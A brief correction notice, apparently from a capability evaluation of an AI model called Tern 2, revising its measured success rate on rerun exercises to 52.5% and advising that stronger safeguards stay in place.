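> **Correction, 20 November 2026.** Tern 2 solved 15 of the 30 disputed exercises when the team reran them. Its measured success rate is now 52.5% (63 of 120), replacing the earlier range of 40% to 65%. Given chance variation, the true rate could still be below 50%, so the team can't confirm that Tern 2 has crossed the threshold. The developer should keep the stronger safeguards in place.
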